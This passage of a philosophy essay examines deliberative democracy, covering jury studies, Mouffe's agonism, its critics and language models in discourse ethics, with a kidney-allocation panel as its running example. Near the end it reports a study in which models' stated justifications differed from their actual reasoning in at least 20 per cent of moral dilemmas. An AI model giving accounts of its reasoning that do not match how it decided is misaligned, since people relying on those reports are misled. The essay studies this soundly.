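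Her main argument was that impartiality requires hearing from actual people. To judge a rule fairly, I have to consider it from other people's positions. I cannot do that if I know only that they are rational beings like me, since I would just imagine myself again. Choosers behind Rawls's veil of ignorance have this problem, because they do not know who anybody is. Actual people can correct my picture of them. For example, the surgeon may imagine that a man of 60 wants more years to travel, when the man actually wants to see his disabled son settled in a home.

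Discourse ethics is well placed to meet this demand because it already requires real participants. Benhabib wanted them to discuss their needs and histories as well as questions of rights. But attention to concrete lives is dangerous when a committee has to choose between patients. In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided who would receive scarce dialysis treatment. The journalist Shana Alexander reported in *Life* in 1962 that its members considered factors such as income, church activity and number of dependants. They knew a good deal about the patients as concrete others, and they favoured people rather like themselves.

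Benhabib's theory can avoid this result because she also kept the generalized other. The man's worry about his son can help the panel understand what losing a chance of a transplant means, and so help it choose a rule. That does not mean the rule should rank patients by how much their families need them.

### Sanders and the jury room

In "Against Deliberation", Sanders (1997) was more pessimistic than the other three. She drew on studies of American juries, which seem well suited to deliberation because ordinary citizens meet in private, with equal votes and a shared duty to consider the evidence. In these studies, women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less and rarely became foreman. Sanders concluded that moving existing institutions closer to the deliberative ideal could make inequality worse. She preferred a politics of testimony, in which people describe their own perspectives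 to a wide audience without having to search for common ground.

She also identified a problem that more argument cannot easily solve. Poama (2020), in *Waiving jury deliberation*, quotes her claim that "prejudice and privilege do not emerge in deliberative settings as bad reasons". Members of the kidney panel ask the retired judge a follow-up question but not the retired cleaner, though nobody says that old people matter less. There is no bad argument to refute, so the participants could follow Habermas's rules conscientiously and never notice the unequal treatment.

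Mendelberg's *The Deliberative Citizen* (2002) reviews much of the evidence. In a typical jury of twelve, three members make over half the statements, and over 20 per cent say almost nothing. Jurors with better jobs and more education speak more because of their status, and others perceive them as more accurate, but their status does not make them more accurate. Older findings on gender show that women participated less in juries, at least until the 1980s.

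An experiment by Kameda and colleagues, which Mendelberg also describes, suggests how a group can overlook good arguments without prejudice against the speaker. Groups of three discussed whether a convicted defendant should receive the death penalty. The most influential members were those whose arguments overlapped most with what the others already knew, regardless of how good the arguments were. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the widely shared arguments to a member who was alone in their view, and that member still converted the sceptical majority two-thirds of the time. People seem to take familiar arguments as a sign of competence. On a panel of surgeons and statisticians, a patient's objection is almost by definition unfamiliar, so the other members may think her ignorant for raising something only she knows.

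### Evidence against the pessimists

Not all the jury studies support Sanders. In *Assessing the Difference Critique of Deliberation*, Hickerson and Gastil (2008) surveyed 3,312 jurors, just over half of them women, at two courthouses in the Seattle area in 2004. Jurors rated their overall experience, their treatment by fellow jurors, the quality of the deliberation and the verdict. If deliberation regularly silences women and people of low status, they should have been less satisfied than other jurors. But gender, ethnicity, education and work status had no significant direct effect on any of the ratings. Most jurors also reported an emotional reaction during the trial (83 per cent of women and 74 per cent of men).

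These results count against the claim that women generally find deliberation alienating. They are weaker evidence about who spoke. Judges would not allow detailed questions about the jury room, so most jurors reported how they felt during the trial rather than during the deliberation. A juror who never expected anyone to listen to her may also be satisfied with very little. The sample was 87 per cent white, so the researchers had to put all other jurors into a single category.

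Hickerson and Gastil also discuss a 2006 study by York and Cornwell, who asked real jurors which members had influenced the deliberation most. Jurors named women as often as men, but they tended to pick people who seemed upper-class. Gender may therefore have become less important in juries while class has not. Poama reviews research on whether deliberation reduces jurors' biases and finds mixed results. In one study, deliberation weakened the stereotypes jurors had brought to the trial but strengthened those the trial had activated. Poama concludes that Sanders was wrong to want jury deliberation abolished, and suggests that defendants should be free to choose a verdict without it.

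Experiments can show more directly what causes unequal participation. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five discuss a question and reach a decision, varying the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Overall, they found a substantial gender gap in how much people spoke and how much authority they had. But the gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

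A plausible explanation is that the others have to convince a lone woman if she can block a decision, but can ignore her under majority rule. When women are the majority, majority rule strengthens their position because they have the votes. The experiment supports the difference theorists, because formally equal members did not have an equal voice. Their opponents can also take some hope from it, because changing the procedure removed the inequality. A kidney panel with one or two dialysis patients should probably require unanimity, while a panel with many of them might do better with a majority vote.

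Deliberative Polls provide the best case for optimism. Luskin, Sood and colleagues found no strong polarization in them. They also looked for domination, where a group's average opinion moves towards that of its socially advantaged members. They found no routine or strong domination, and the slight tendency that did appear was away from the advantaged members' opinions. This is good evidence that the privileged do not automatically prevail in moderated discussion. But the study measured changes of opinion, not how much respect people received, and it could not detect any influence that advantaged people already had on the choice of questions.

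### Whether reason has a style

Defenders of discourse ethics can reply that the difference theorists are appealing to Habermas's own ideal. His conditions don't require a speaker to be eloquent or calm, and if the panel ignores a woman because she cries, it violates the right of expression that his rules give her. Habermas had some experience of the problem himself, since he struggled to speak fluently as a child after cleft palate surgery.

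This reply works against anyone who thinks the ideal approves of such exclusion, and most theorists of difference rely on some ideal of equal participation. But it does not answer Sanders, who doubted that participants would notice the exclusion, and it does not address the sources of inequality. Deveaux, in *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women*, points out that people readily carry relations of subordination from private and social life into political deliberation. A daughter whose family expects her to donate a kidney may have the right to object at a hearing but still have to go home with them afterwards.

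Chambers offers a better reply, which accepts Young's criticism and keeps the emphasis on reasons. She thinks it is a mistake to equate having good reasons with speaking in a particular way. The woman who sleeps through her dialysis days has given a reason to doubt that a year on dialysis is worth as much as a year with a working kidney. A doctor could have stated the same reason in a journal article. Listeners have to work out what her story implies, just as they would with a survival curve.

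Stories can mislead too. The bad clinic one patient describes may be unusual, and the transplant centres can hire professionals to tell moving stories. A photogenic child with kidney failure will probably attract more sympathy than a bad-tempered man of 60, so a panel that welcomes stories may create a new kind of inequality. Young knew this and devoted part of *Inclusion and Democracy* to manipulation and deceit. Formal arguments can also deceive, and she proposed examining every kind of speech critically without dismissing any in advance.

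Benhabib objected to Young that greeting, storytelling and rhetoric belong to informal communication and cannot become the language of legislatures, because citizens are entitled to public reasons for the laws that bind them. A kidney allocation rule justified by one patient's story would give the other patients little to argue with. Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, a paper on modes of communication in deliberation, suggests a way to combine the two positions. Wu treats democracy as a system of connected settings and argues that rhetoric and narrative belong in several of them if they meet minimum standards. Patients could therefore tell their stories at the hearing and the committee could later give general reasons for its rule, but this only works if those reasons answer what the patients said.

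### Measuring stories as well as arguments

If researchers measure only formal argument, they will miss much of what Young wanted people to hear. *AQuA* (2024), a paper on automated scoring, describes an index that many researchers use, which Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003. Its five dimensions are equality of participation, level of justification, content of justification, respect and constructive politics. A surgeon who says "we should count life years because they measure benefit" has linked a conclusion to a reason. The woman who describes her dialysis days leaves her listeners to draw the conclusion, so she may get a lower score for justification.

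Many researchers now distinguish two sets of criteria for deliberation. Type I deliberation covers Habermasian standards such as rationality and civility. Bächtiger and Beste call this older conception "classic" and also include listening, reflection and sincerity in it. Type II deliberation adds other forms of communication, including emotion, storytelling and humour. Counting these forms doesn't imply that each instance is valuable, since a joke can either relieve tension on a panel or humiliate one of its members.

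Researchers can use language models to look for both types in far more text than people could read. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (October 2026), Frey, Bhattacharya, Wiedemann and Puschmann compared several open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They chose the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and computing power required, and used it to classify 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on the social network X. They conclude that such models can reliably detect even complex Type II forms.

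One difficulty they had to deal with is class imbalance, which arises when a category is much rarer than its opposite. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 comments contain a personal story. A program that labels every comment "no story" is right 98 per cent of the time and finds nothing. A second program finds 15 of the 20 stories but also mislabels 30 ordinary comments as stories:

accuracy = (15 + 950) / 1,000 = 96.5%

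share of stories found = 15 / 20 = 75%

share of "story" labels that are correct = 15 / 45 = 33%

The second program is less accurate overall but much more useful, even though two-thirds of its "story" labels are wrong. Imbalance also affects training, because few of the examples belong to the rare category. The cues for Type II forms are also often implicit. "My father got the call at four in the morning" contains no word that marks it as a story, and readers who know nothing about transplants may not realise what the call was about.

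The results on X fit part of the difference theorists' argument. Public speakers' posts were mostly civil, rational and constructive, and appealed to the common good. Other users showed more humour and negative emotion and were more often uncivil, but they also engaged more with one another. A score based on civility and justification would favour the public speakers, even though discussion also depends on people replying to one another. However, the study does not show that anyone undervalued the other users, and many public speakers have professional reasons to be careful about what they post.

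*Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Kroon, Trilling and colleagues, 2025) compared over 50 metrics of Habermasian qualities, such as rationality and interactivity, on 3,862 comments that people had coded by hand. Performance varied strongly between groups of models. A researcher's choice of tool can therefore affect how deliberative a discussion appears, which is a reason for caution about automated scores.

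Models that can recognise stories may not tell them well. In the simulated policy discussions of *Towards Deliberating Agents* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.41 out of 10 for justified reasoning and 2.43 for storytelling. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a system can do very well on the classic criteria and badly on the ones Young cared about, a difference that a single average score would hide.

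### Patients' testimony in a medical discussion

On the kidney panel, medical language makes some testimony easier to use than the rest. Consider what would happen if the members took the woman's account of her dialysis days seriously, and others confirmed it. They might decide that a year on dialysis should count as half a year. The gains of the woman of 35 and the man of 60 would then change as follows:

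her gain = 27 − (12 × 0.5) = 21 years, instead of 15

his gain = 13 − (5 × 0.5) = 10.5 years, instead of 8

An older patient's story has increased the younger patient's lead from 7 years to 10.5, so it did more than support the older patient's own case. It gave the panel information about what the formula had been measuring, and the new weight would reverse the order of some other pairs of patients. This is what Young meant by treating different social positions as a source of knowledge.

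Other testimony does not fit the formula at all. The man of 60 may say that after six years on the list he feels the hospital has given up on him. His complaint is about respect, so changing the value of a dialysis year would not address it. The daughter who feels pressure to donate is not a patient, so the survival data do not include her. Somebody whose doctor never referred him for a transplant is missing from both the list and the hearing. Among the older patients who do attend, the panel will probably listen most easily to those who talk most like doctors.

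The committee could reduce these losses by writing down its understanding of each speaker's objection and asking the speaker whether it is right. The woman might accept "dialysis years are worth less" as a fair summary. The man might reject "patient requests more credit for waiting time" because he had not asked for credit. In that case, the committee has not yet understood the objection its rule is supposed to answer.

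## Conflict and exclusion: the agonist objection

Suppose the committee rewrites each objection until the speaker recognises it, adjusts the kidney rule, and gets everyone to sign, including the surgeons, the transplant centres, the woman of 35 and the man of 60. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe would still deny that they had reached a consensus without exclusion, because she thinks that is impossible. Her view is a form of agonism (from the Greek *agon*, a contest), which holds that reasoning cannot remove political conflict and that democracy should give it an acceptable form.

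Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, argues that the obstacles to ideal discussion are "ontological", meaning that they are part of the nature of social life. She complains that Habermas's followers see only practical obstacles, such as lack of time and people's stubbornness. Her argument builds on *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which she wrote with the theorist Ernesto Laclau.

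### The argument step by step

Mouffe's case against rational consensus comes to this:

1. People form political identities by distinguishing an "us" from a "them".
2. Every political settlement shuts out other possible settlements, and power helps to determine which ones.
3. A consensus without exclusion is therefore impossible in principle.
4. Calling a settlement rational hides the exclusion and makes it harder to challenge.

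For the first step, Mouffe (2000), in *The Democratic Paradox*, borrows the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea of a "constitutive outside". A group's identity depends on what it is not, so the group can never define itself completely from within. An association of dialysis patients, for example, makes sense only because other people do not need dialysis. Some of those other people decide who gets a kidney. Most such differences are harmless, but they become antagonistic when people start to see the others as enemies, which Mouffe thinks can always happen. She takes the distinction between friend and enemy from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, but rejects his conclusion that liberal democracy cannot work.

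The second step relies on Mouffe's unusual view that power creates groups, as well as being something one existing group exercises over another. Before anyone proposed to rank patients by expected years of life, for example, few people of 60 would have thought of themselves as "older candidates" with a common cause. Mouffe uses "hegemony" for the point at which people take an arrangement produced by power to be the objective way things are. If a committee uses "benefit" to mean "years of life gained" and no longer notices that it could mean something else, that usage has become hegemonic.

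She thinks this applies to fair procedures too. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, she argues that people can follow a procedure only if they already share many practices and judgements, for instance about what counts as a relevant remark, and that these practices belong to particular ways of life. Habermasians regard such ways of life as impediments to ideal discussion, but in her view discussion would be impossible without them. Wittgenstein compared such ideal conditions to ice, on which we cannot walk because there is no friction.

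The last step explains why Mouffe thinks the matter is urgent. People who lose a vote can say that the majority chose badly, but objecting to an outcome described as "rational" looks like rejecting reason. Mouffe wants decision-makers to admit that they ended the discussion by making a choice, and to take responsibility for what they ruled out. On her account, it would be misleading to report that the better argument eliminated age matching, which the American committee dropped after a legal warning.

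### From enemies to adversaries

Mouffe argues that democrats cannot abolish conflict but can make it less dangerous. She calls the permanent possibility of hostility "the political", and the institutions and practices that try to contain it "politics". She distinguishes antagonism, a struggle between enemies who want to destroy each other, from agonism, a struggle between adversaries who attack each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. *The Democratic Paradox* describes adversaries as "friendly enemies" who share a symbolic space, roughly a common political world, but want to organise it differently.

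Adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, which Mouffe calls a "conflictual consensus". For example, a campaigner for younger patients may say that equality means counting every year of life the same, while a campaigner for older patients may say it means giving every person the same chance of a kidney. A conflictual consensus looks much like the meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer describe, in which people accept each other's values as legitimate. But Mouffe expects one interpretation to become the new hegemony for a time, and she thinks winning over an opponent is more like conversion than rational persuasion.

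She also thinks that people become loyal to democracy by identifying with it, so politics should offer them rival causes to care about. She was writing when Tony Blair in Britain and Gerhard Schröder in Germany were moving their parties to the centre. Mouffe argued that when the main parties agree, voters who feel left out turn to right-wing populists as the only visible opposition. Later elections seemed to fit her argument, but testing her causal claim would require comparing countries where the main parties converged with countries where they did not. The American voters who deliberated for a weekend disliked the other party less afterwards, which is some evidence that reasoned discussion can turn enemies into adversaries.

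Mouffe wants pluralism to have limits. Electra's *agonistic democracy and populism*, a later restatement of her position, reserves the category of enemy for those who reject the conflictual consensus. A campaigner who said that old people have no right to be heard about kidneys would fall outside that consensus. Mouffe asks only that democrats who draw this line call it a political decision, not a requirement of reason. She applies the same standard to the radical left. In *Agonistics* (2013) she writes that people who want emancipation must give up hope of a fully reconciled society, including a communist one.

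### An objection that fair rules would not answer

Mouffe objects that even a fair hearing has to end in one rule, which shuts out others. This is easy to confuse with the complaint that the rules of discussion are biased, but it would be just as strong against a hearing that Young and Fraser could not fault. Such a hearing would take place when dialysis patients are free, after they have met on their own to work out what they want to say. The committee would take their stories as seriously as survival curves.

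So a person could accept everything the theorists of difference say and still hope for a rational consensus, since their remedies would bring it closer. Conversely, someone might think a particular hearing was perfectly fair and still agree with Mouffe that its outcome was an act of power. Her point also differs from Rescher's defence of acquiescence, since she would find exclusion even in a unanimous vote.

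This makes Mouffe's objection hard to answer and hard to test. Karpowitz and colleagues found that the gender gap in speaking disappeared when they changed the decision rule. That result mattered to the debate about bias, but no experiment of that kind could count for or against Mouffe's objection.

### Excluding options and excluding people

The inference that consensus is impossible is rather hasty. Every decision excludes options, but excluding an option does not in itself exclude a person or override anyone's objection. A committee that meets on Tuesday, for example, has only ruled out other days. If every patient, on reflection, wants a ban on selling places on the list, the ban rules out a possibility that none of them wants.

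Fuat Gürsözlü, who defended Mouffe in a 2009 article, connects the two by saying that when people rule out a course of action they also exclude the groups whose interests it would have served. This is often true, and scarcity makes it true of kidneys. Take the compromise in which 20 of every 100 kidneys go to those who have waited longest. Compared with the pure life-years rule, 20 younger patients a year go without:

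years of life the younger patients lose = 20 × 15 = 300

years of life the older patients gain = 20 × 8 = 160

Nobody knows in advance who the 20 younger patients will be, and some may have signed the agreement.

But (U) allows for people who accept a rule and still lose by it. A young woman might accept a rule under which she later loses a kidney because she thinks every alternative would be worse for somebody else. To show that the consensus excludes her, Mouffe must also show that power shaped her acceptance, so that under other arrangements she would have wanted something else. Sometimes there is good evidence for this, as when patients have never heard of any other rule, but it is very hard to establish for every possible agreement. The premise about identities does not establish it either, because it shows only that hostility could always break out, and people who might one day become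 enemies can still agree now. Mouffe gives strong reasons to think that consensus is fragile and that someone usually loses by it, but weaker reasons to think that no consensus could ever include everyone.

### Four other agonists

Another critic of consensus, the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, looked for exclusion in language. In *The Differend* (1983) he described conflicts that nobody can judge fairly because the two sides share no rule of judgement, so a judge who applies one side's rule wrongs the other. He distinguished a plaintiff, who can prove the damage she has suffered, from a victim, who has lost the means of proving it. Mouffe's adversaries at least share the words "liberty" and "equality", but the believer who thinks that surgeons kill brain-dead donors may find that the committee has a form for requesting a religious exemption and none for reporting a killing.

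The French philosopher Jacques Rancière asked who counts as a speaker. In *Disagreement* (1995) he retells the story of the Roman plebeians who withdrew to the Aventine Hill. The patricians saw no point in talking to them because they heard the plebeians' speech as mere noise. Rancière calls the normal distribution of places and roles "the police", and uses "politics" only for moments when people without a place in it act as the equals of those who have one. Habermas's access rule admits everyone able to speak, but someone has to recognise what they say as speech. If people whom no doctor had ever referred for a transplant took the committee's seats and began to discuss the agenda, Rancière would call this politics, though the chair would probably treat it as a disturbance.

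In *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics* (1993), the political theorist Bonnie Honig examines what follows a settlement. She argues that every order produces "remainders", people or parts of people that do not fit it. For example, a rule that defines the good transplant candidate also creates the "non-compliant" patient, who misses dialysis because he cannot leave work. Honig would look for him without waiting for him to complain. Mouffe thinks Honig and the American theorist William Connolly are too hopeful, because they leave open the possibility that politics could one day fully coincide with ethics.

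The Canadian philosopher James Tully is the agonist closest to Habermas. In *Strange Multiplicity* (1995), which deals largely with Indigenous peoples and the constitutions imposed on them, he treats a constitution as a continuing negotiation whose parties may question the terms in which they negotiate. For Tully, people are free if they can challenge the rules they live under while they follow them, whether or not they ever agree. Paxton, who has studied how to build agonistic institutions, associates Tully and Connolly with respect and understanding between opponents, and Mouffe with motivating people to take part. A moderator could make good use of Tully's advice to listen, whereas Mouffe's advice is mainly for parties and movements.

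### Knops and the charge of self-contradiction

The British political theorist Andrew Knops made two charges against Mouffe in 2007 and defended them in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation* (2012). The first is that she commits a performative contradiction, because her claim that universal rational consensus is impossible is itself universal, and she supports it with reasons that everyone is supposed to accept. The second is that her agonism depends on agreement about liberty, equality and what counts as oppression, so she relies on the kind of consensus she denies.

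The first charge is weaker than it looks. It relies on Habermas's view that anyone who gives reasons presupposes that everyone could come to accept them, but Mouffe may want only to persuade her readers. Her thesis is also about political settlements rather than being one itself, so she can hope everyone will accept it, just as a historian can hope to convince everyone that no peace treaty has ever satisfied all parties. Knops has a better case when Mouffe goes further and rejects any universal standpoint of reason, because it is then unclear what standing her own theory has.

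Gürsözlü answers the second charge by saying that Mouffe never claimed to stand outside hegemony, and that the agreement on liberty and equality is itself a hegemony, which excludes people who reject those values. Knops replies that if some agreements are less partial than others, we must be able to conceive of a least partial one, which would include the interests of all. But the least partial agreement need not include everyone's interests. Suppose that three possible rules leave 50, 40 and 30 patients with a good objection. The least partial rule still leaves 30. Knops would need to refute Mouffe's central claim that something prevents the number from falling to zero.

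Gürsözlü's answer is consistent, but it faces an objection from Allyn Fives, who criticised both Mouffe and Knops in 2009. Fives argued that without a standard independent of context, agonists cannot tell good political positions from bad ones. If a man asks why he should treat older patients as equals, Mouffe can invite him to identify with democratic values, but she cannot show him that he is mistaken. Knops thinks Habermas can, because anyone who disputes the freedom to question is exercising it. But that argument, like the one against the moral sceptic, supports only the rules of arguing, so Habermasians also need a further argument to show that the man is mistaken.

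Knops proposes a compromise in which agonists give up the claim that consensus is impossible in principle and instead presume that each actual agreement is hegemonic until evidence shows otherwise. Agonism then becomes a theory of the "moment of difference" in a longer process that leads from more partial to less partial agreement. This would be a sensible working rule for a committee, but agonists refuse it because it turns conflict into a stage on the way to consensus. Tryggvason (2018), in *Democratic Education and Agonism*, argues that assimilating agonism in this way is incompatible with Mouffe's theory. He is right, but Knops and Gürsözlü leave open whether Mouffe ought to have held that theory.

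### Erman on what conflict presupposes

In *What Is Wrong with Agonistic Pluralism?* (2009), the Swedish political theorist Eva Erman attacked Mouffe's idea of conflict. She argued that two people cannot be in conflict unless they share some idea of what is at stake. The surgeon and the man of 60 oppose each other about the kidney list only because both understand what the list is for. Erman traced this shared understanding to deliberation, in Habermas's sense of speech that raises and tests validity claims.

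Erman's argument makes it harder to distinguish antagonism from agonism. Mouffe says that enemies, unlike adversaries, have no common symbolic space. If even enemies need one to oppose each other, it is unclear when they become adversaries. Erman adds that people work out who they are partly by talking to others, so nobody can know in advance that a conflict is permanent.

An agonist can accept that conflict requires understanding, because people who understand what they are fighting about may still have no prospect of agreeing. Mouffe can also repair her distinction by saying that enemies lack a shared *political* space, meaning that they do not accept each other as legitimate opponents, even though they may understand each other well, as two armies can.

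The repair does not explain how enemies come to accept each other. Mouffe appeals to passionate identification with democratic values, but people can identify just as passionately with a cause hostile to those values. John Dryzek raised a related worry in a 2005 article on divided societies. If politics draws its energy from people's identities, they may find it harder to change those identities, as Mouffe's conversion requires. She can answer that identities are never fixed, but this shows only that change is possible, not how to bring it about. Erman does offer a mechanism, which is that opponents who have to answer each other's reasons may revise their view of each other. Her argument does not refute the claim that conflict is permanent, but it does reveal a gap in Mouffe's theory.

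### The fallibilist defence

Habermasians can reply more simply that they never regarded any actual consensus as final. For Habermas, a rational claim is one that is open to criticism. Knops therefore equates the agonists' "contingency", the fact that every settlement could have been different and may be overturned, with the Habermasians' "fallibility". He also points out that the right to question any assertion is already a right to contest it. If somebody shows that the kidney rule neglects rural patients, the supposed consensus was defective by Habermas's own standard.

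This answers critics who accuse discourse ethics of declaring disputes closed forever, but it does not remove the disagreement with Mouffe, because fallible and contingent mean different things. A fallible agreement may turn out to be mistaken, which implies there is something to be mistaken about. When people correct it, they hope the new rule is better in a sense that all could recognise. A contingent agreement merely holds for the time being. Mouffe expects the next kidney rule to have its own losers, and sees no reason why successive rules should approach one that everybody could accept.

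Agonists also doubt that a right to object helps people much if they lack power. Patients may be free to challenge the survival model for ten years, but only the transplant centres can pay a statistician to build another. Habermas could treat this as a violation of equal access, and public money for a second model would suit both him and the agonists. They agree that every settlement is open to challenge and that real settlements tend to look more neutral than they are. They still disagree about whether repeated challenges bring people closer to a rational consensus, and no series of failed or successful agreements could decide that.

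### A kidney rule that everyone has signed

The two sides would differ in how they treat the signed rule, which reserves 20 kidneys for the patients who have waited longest.

| | A Habermasian | Mouffe |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The reasons for the rule and the committee's answer to each objection | The rejected rules, who wanted them and who had the power to decide |
| Reopen | When someone points to an overlooked person, effect or argument | When opponents have enough support to seek another rule |
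| Contest | With reasons that all affected could accept | With organised campaigns for a rival idea of equality |

A Habermasian would first ask whether the signatures express conviction, since some people may have signed because they were tired. If the signatories were convinced, the minutes can record that the committee found the rule justified, subject to correction. Mouffe would add that the committee *decided* to reserve 20 kidneys and could have reserved 10 or 30, or held a lottery. A Habermasian has no reason to refuse this, because (U) does not single out the number 20.

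Knops thinks people discover the limits of their understanding when others respond in ways they did not predict. As a further check, the committee could therefore write down how it expects an absent group to react, and then ask that group. It might predict that rural patients will welcome the reserve, but learn that they care more about transport because they cannot reach the hospital before the kidney spoils. Honig would want someone to follow the patients whom the clinics have labelled non-compliant, and Tully would want the meaning of "benefit" to stay open to renegotiation along with the numbers.

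Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, takes a position between the two columns. She is a deliberative democrat who thinks her colleagues were wrong to exclude self-interest and bargaining, because questions of common concern usually have winners and losers. She would probably want the transplant centres to state beside their signatures how much income each version of the rule would bring them. Others need this information to judge the centres' arguments, even though the income does not justify the rule.

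The two views differ most in practice over reopening a settled decision. Suppose that after three years the transplant centres pay for a campaign, much of it on television, to abolish the reserve, and offer no new evidence. A man who has waited six years and is nearly at the front of the reserve queue would lose his place. The Habermasian can tell the centres that they owe him a reason he could accept. Mouffe opposes subordination, so she would want him to fight back, but a contest of campaigns favours whoever has money and energy, and he spends three days a week on dialysis. Suppose instead that he wants to enlarge the reserve, and the committee tells him every year that it has already heard his argument. The demand for new reasons now works against him, and he might do better by campaigning with two hundred other patients and a sympathetic member of parliament.

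## Real and simulated dialogue

Habermas wrote that discourse ethics "stands or falls" partly with the assumption that people must hold a real discourse to justify a norm, and cannot run it as a hypothetical argument in one person's mind. Monti (2026) quotes the passage in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*. On this view, a committee cannot justify a norm by working out for itself what a dialysis patient would say and what everyone would accept. This holds even if its members know the arguments and want to spare a man who, after three days a week of treatment, has little strength for hearings and campaigns. Language models make such substitutes more tempting, since a model can draft an older patient's objections in seconds.

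### Why one head is not enough

Other people can correct a person's description of his own interests. The man of 60 may say that he needs a kidney soon because he cannot bear dialysis. A nurse who knows him may answer that he tolerates the treatment well but is exhausted by the four-hour round trip. If she is right, a clinic nearer home would help him more than a higher place on the list. Habermas thought that people interpret their needs through shared values, so nobody can revise these interpretations alone. A committee member who only imagined the man's case would probably repeat his mistake or make one of her own.

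Interests also change during the exchange. The man may arrive wanting a rule based on waiting time alone, hear the 35-year-old woman explain what she has put off until she gets a kidney, and leave wanting only some kidneys reserved for the people who have waited longest. A survey taken the week before would have recorded a preference he no longer has.

Habermas also cared about what an agreement does for the people who reach it. He wrote that only a shared process gives them "the knowledge that they have collectively become convinced of something". In a related argument against Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A patient who would have swapped dialysis appointments last week, had anyone asked, does not owe anyone the swap today.

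A perfect predictor would foresee the nurse's correction and the man's change of mind, so the committee would get the right answer without the meeting. But the man himself would not have agreed to anything. How much that matters depends on whether we want discussion mainly to find a good rule or also to give people a reason to regard the rule as their own.

### The case for imagined agreement

Habermas also has to rely on hypothetical agreement. (D) refers to norms that everyone *could* accept, and no hearing can include everyone who may one day need a kidney. The rule will still bind patients who join the list next year. If it binds them because they could have accepted it, then for most people its binding force does not come from actual participation.

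Some philosophers therefore give hypothetical agreement the central role. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. One person can apply this test by comparing objections, much as the man and the woman did when they revised the life-years rule. A conscientious official who thinks hard about absent patients may also treat them better than a tired committee that has heard only the transplant centres.

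Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, distinguish a "hard" version of Habermas's programme, in which the affected people actually argue, from a "soft" one, in which somebody models their objections beforehand. The two can work together, because a committee that models objections will be better prepared for a hearing with the affected people. The risk is that it will then cancel the hearing and not find out which objections it had imagined wrongly.

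### People who cannot speak for themselves

There is no choice between the hard and soft versions for people who cannot argue for themselves, such as a two-year-old with kidney failure, a woman with advanced dementia or a patient who will be born in 2060. Others have to argue for them, and these advocates can make different kinds of mistakes.

Habermas dealt with a similar problem when he wrote about animals. *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) discusses a passage in which he held that when animals take part in our interactions, we owe them something like a "fiduciary responsibility", the duty of a trustee who looks after another's claims. He limited this duty to particular interactions, so it fits an infant, whom parents and nurses look after every day, better than it fits future people, with whom nobody interacts. But future people will be full participants one day, so a defender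 of Habermas can say that they already belong to the discourse and are only absent from this session.

He also relied openly on hypothetical consent in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), his book on genetic engineering. He argued that doctors may presume a future person's consent to an intervention that prevents an extreme evil, but that parents may not presume consent to traits they happen to prefer. This argument supports treating the two-year-old's kidney failure, since we can safely assume that he would agree. The committee cannot use it to decide how many older patients should wait longer for his sake, because he might reasonably have accepted several different answers.

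An advocate's claims are more trustworthy when something can correct them. Adults who had kidney failure as children can tell the committee whether paediatricians have described it accurately. The woman with dementia may have told her friends what she wanted, but those wishes may not fit her life now. The son who speaks for her may be hoping to avoid donating a kidney himself, so the committee would benefit from hearing a second advocate who has no such stake.

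Future patients are the hardest case, because no one can ask them in time. The committee cannot store kidneys for them, but its rule can still affect them by discouraging families from donating or by requiring good records for later reviewers. Advocates for future patients can argue fairly confidently for trust and good records, but much less confidently about how those patients will weigh youth against waiting time, which is a good reason to make the rule easy to change.

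### What a language model could vouch for

Suppose a language model, rather than a surgeon, produces the sentence "This kidney ought to go to the younger patient, because she will gain more years from it." The sentence raises the same three validity claims for anyone who reads it, but Monti argues in a 2026 article in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that nobody vouches for them.

A speaker who vouches for the truth of a statement must be able to defend it against factual doubts. Monti objects that a model draws its statements from its training texts and has no experience of its own to check them against. This is his weakest point. The surgeon also relies on a statistician's table, because she has not followed thousands of transplants for thirty years herself. A hospital could connect a model to its patient records, have it compare its earlier predictions with the outcomes, and correct it when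 they differ.

Rightness is harder for a model because, according to Monti, claims about norms rest on social relationships between people who live under shared norms. A surgeon who endorses the life-years rule accepts that it will apply to her father, and her colleagues can call her a hypocrite if she asks for an exception. A model has no family and will never need a kidney, so it gives up nothing by endorsing the rule.

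Speakers can show that they are sincere only by acting in line with what they say. Monti thinks that models have no inner states that their words could express truthfully or falsely. Henselmans and colleagues provide some relevant evidence, though they were not testing sincerity. They gave nine models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas and classified the type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, in the reasoning before each verdict and in the justification afterwards. In every model they could compare, the two types differed in at least 20 per cent of the dilemmas. People also decide for one reason and give another, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a model cannot be sincere. But someone could not safely take the stated justification as a report of how the model reached its verdict.

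Monti's broader argument is about what Habermas calls the lifeworld, the background of shared practices and relationships from which people speak. Models learn from texts written by people who had such a background, but the models do not live in one themselves. They also cannot revise the guidelines they operate under. If developers ban a word, Monti writes, the chatbot cannot use it, contest the ban or change the norm. He concludes that models give communicative performances without being communicative agents, and calls them "linguistic machines".

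Monti still sees a risk of domination in people's use of chatbots. People work out what they want partly through the words available to them, and chatbots now supply many of those words. The 60-year-old man who feels that the hospital has given up on him might ask a chatbot to help with his statement and end up requesting more credit for waiting time, which is not what he meant. If millions of people borrow their moral vocabulary from a few companies' products, those companies gain an influence over public argument that users cannot contest on equal terms.

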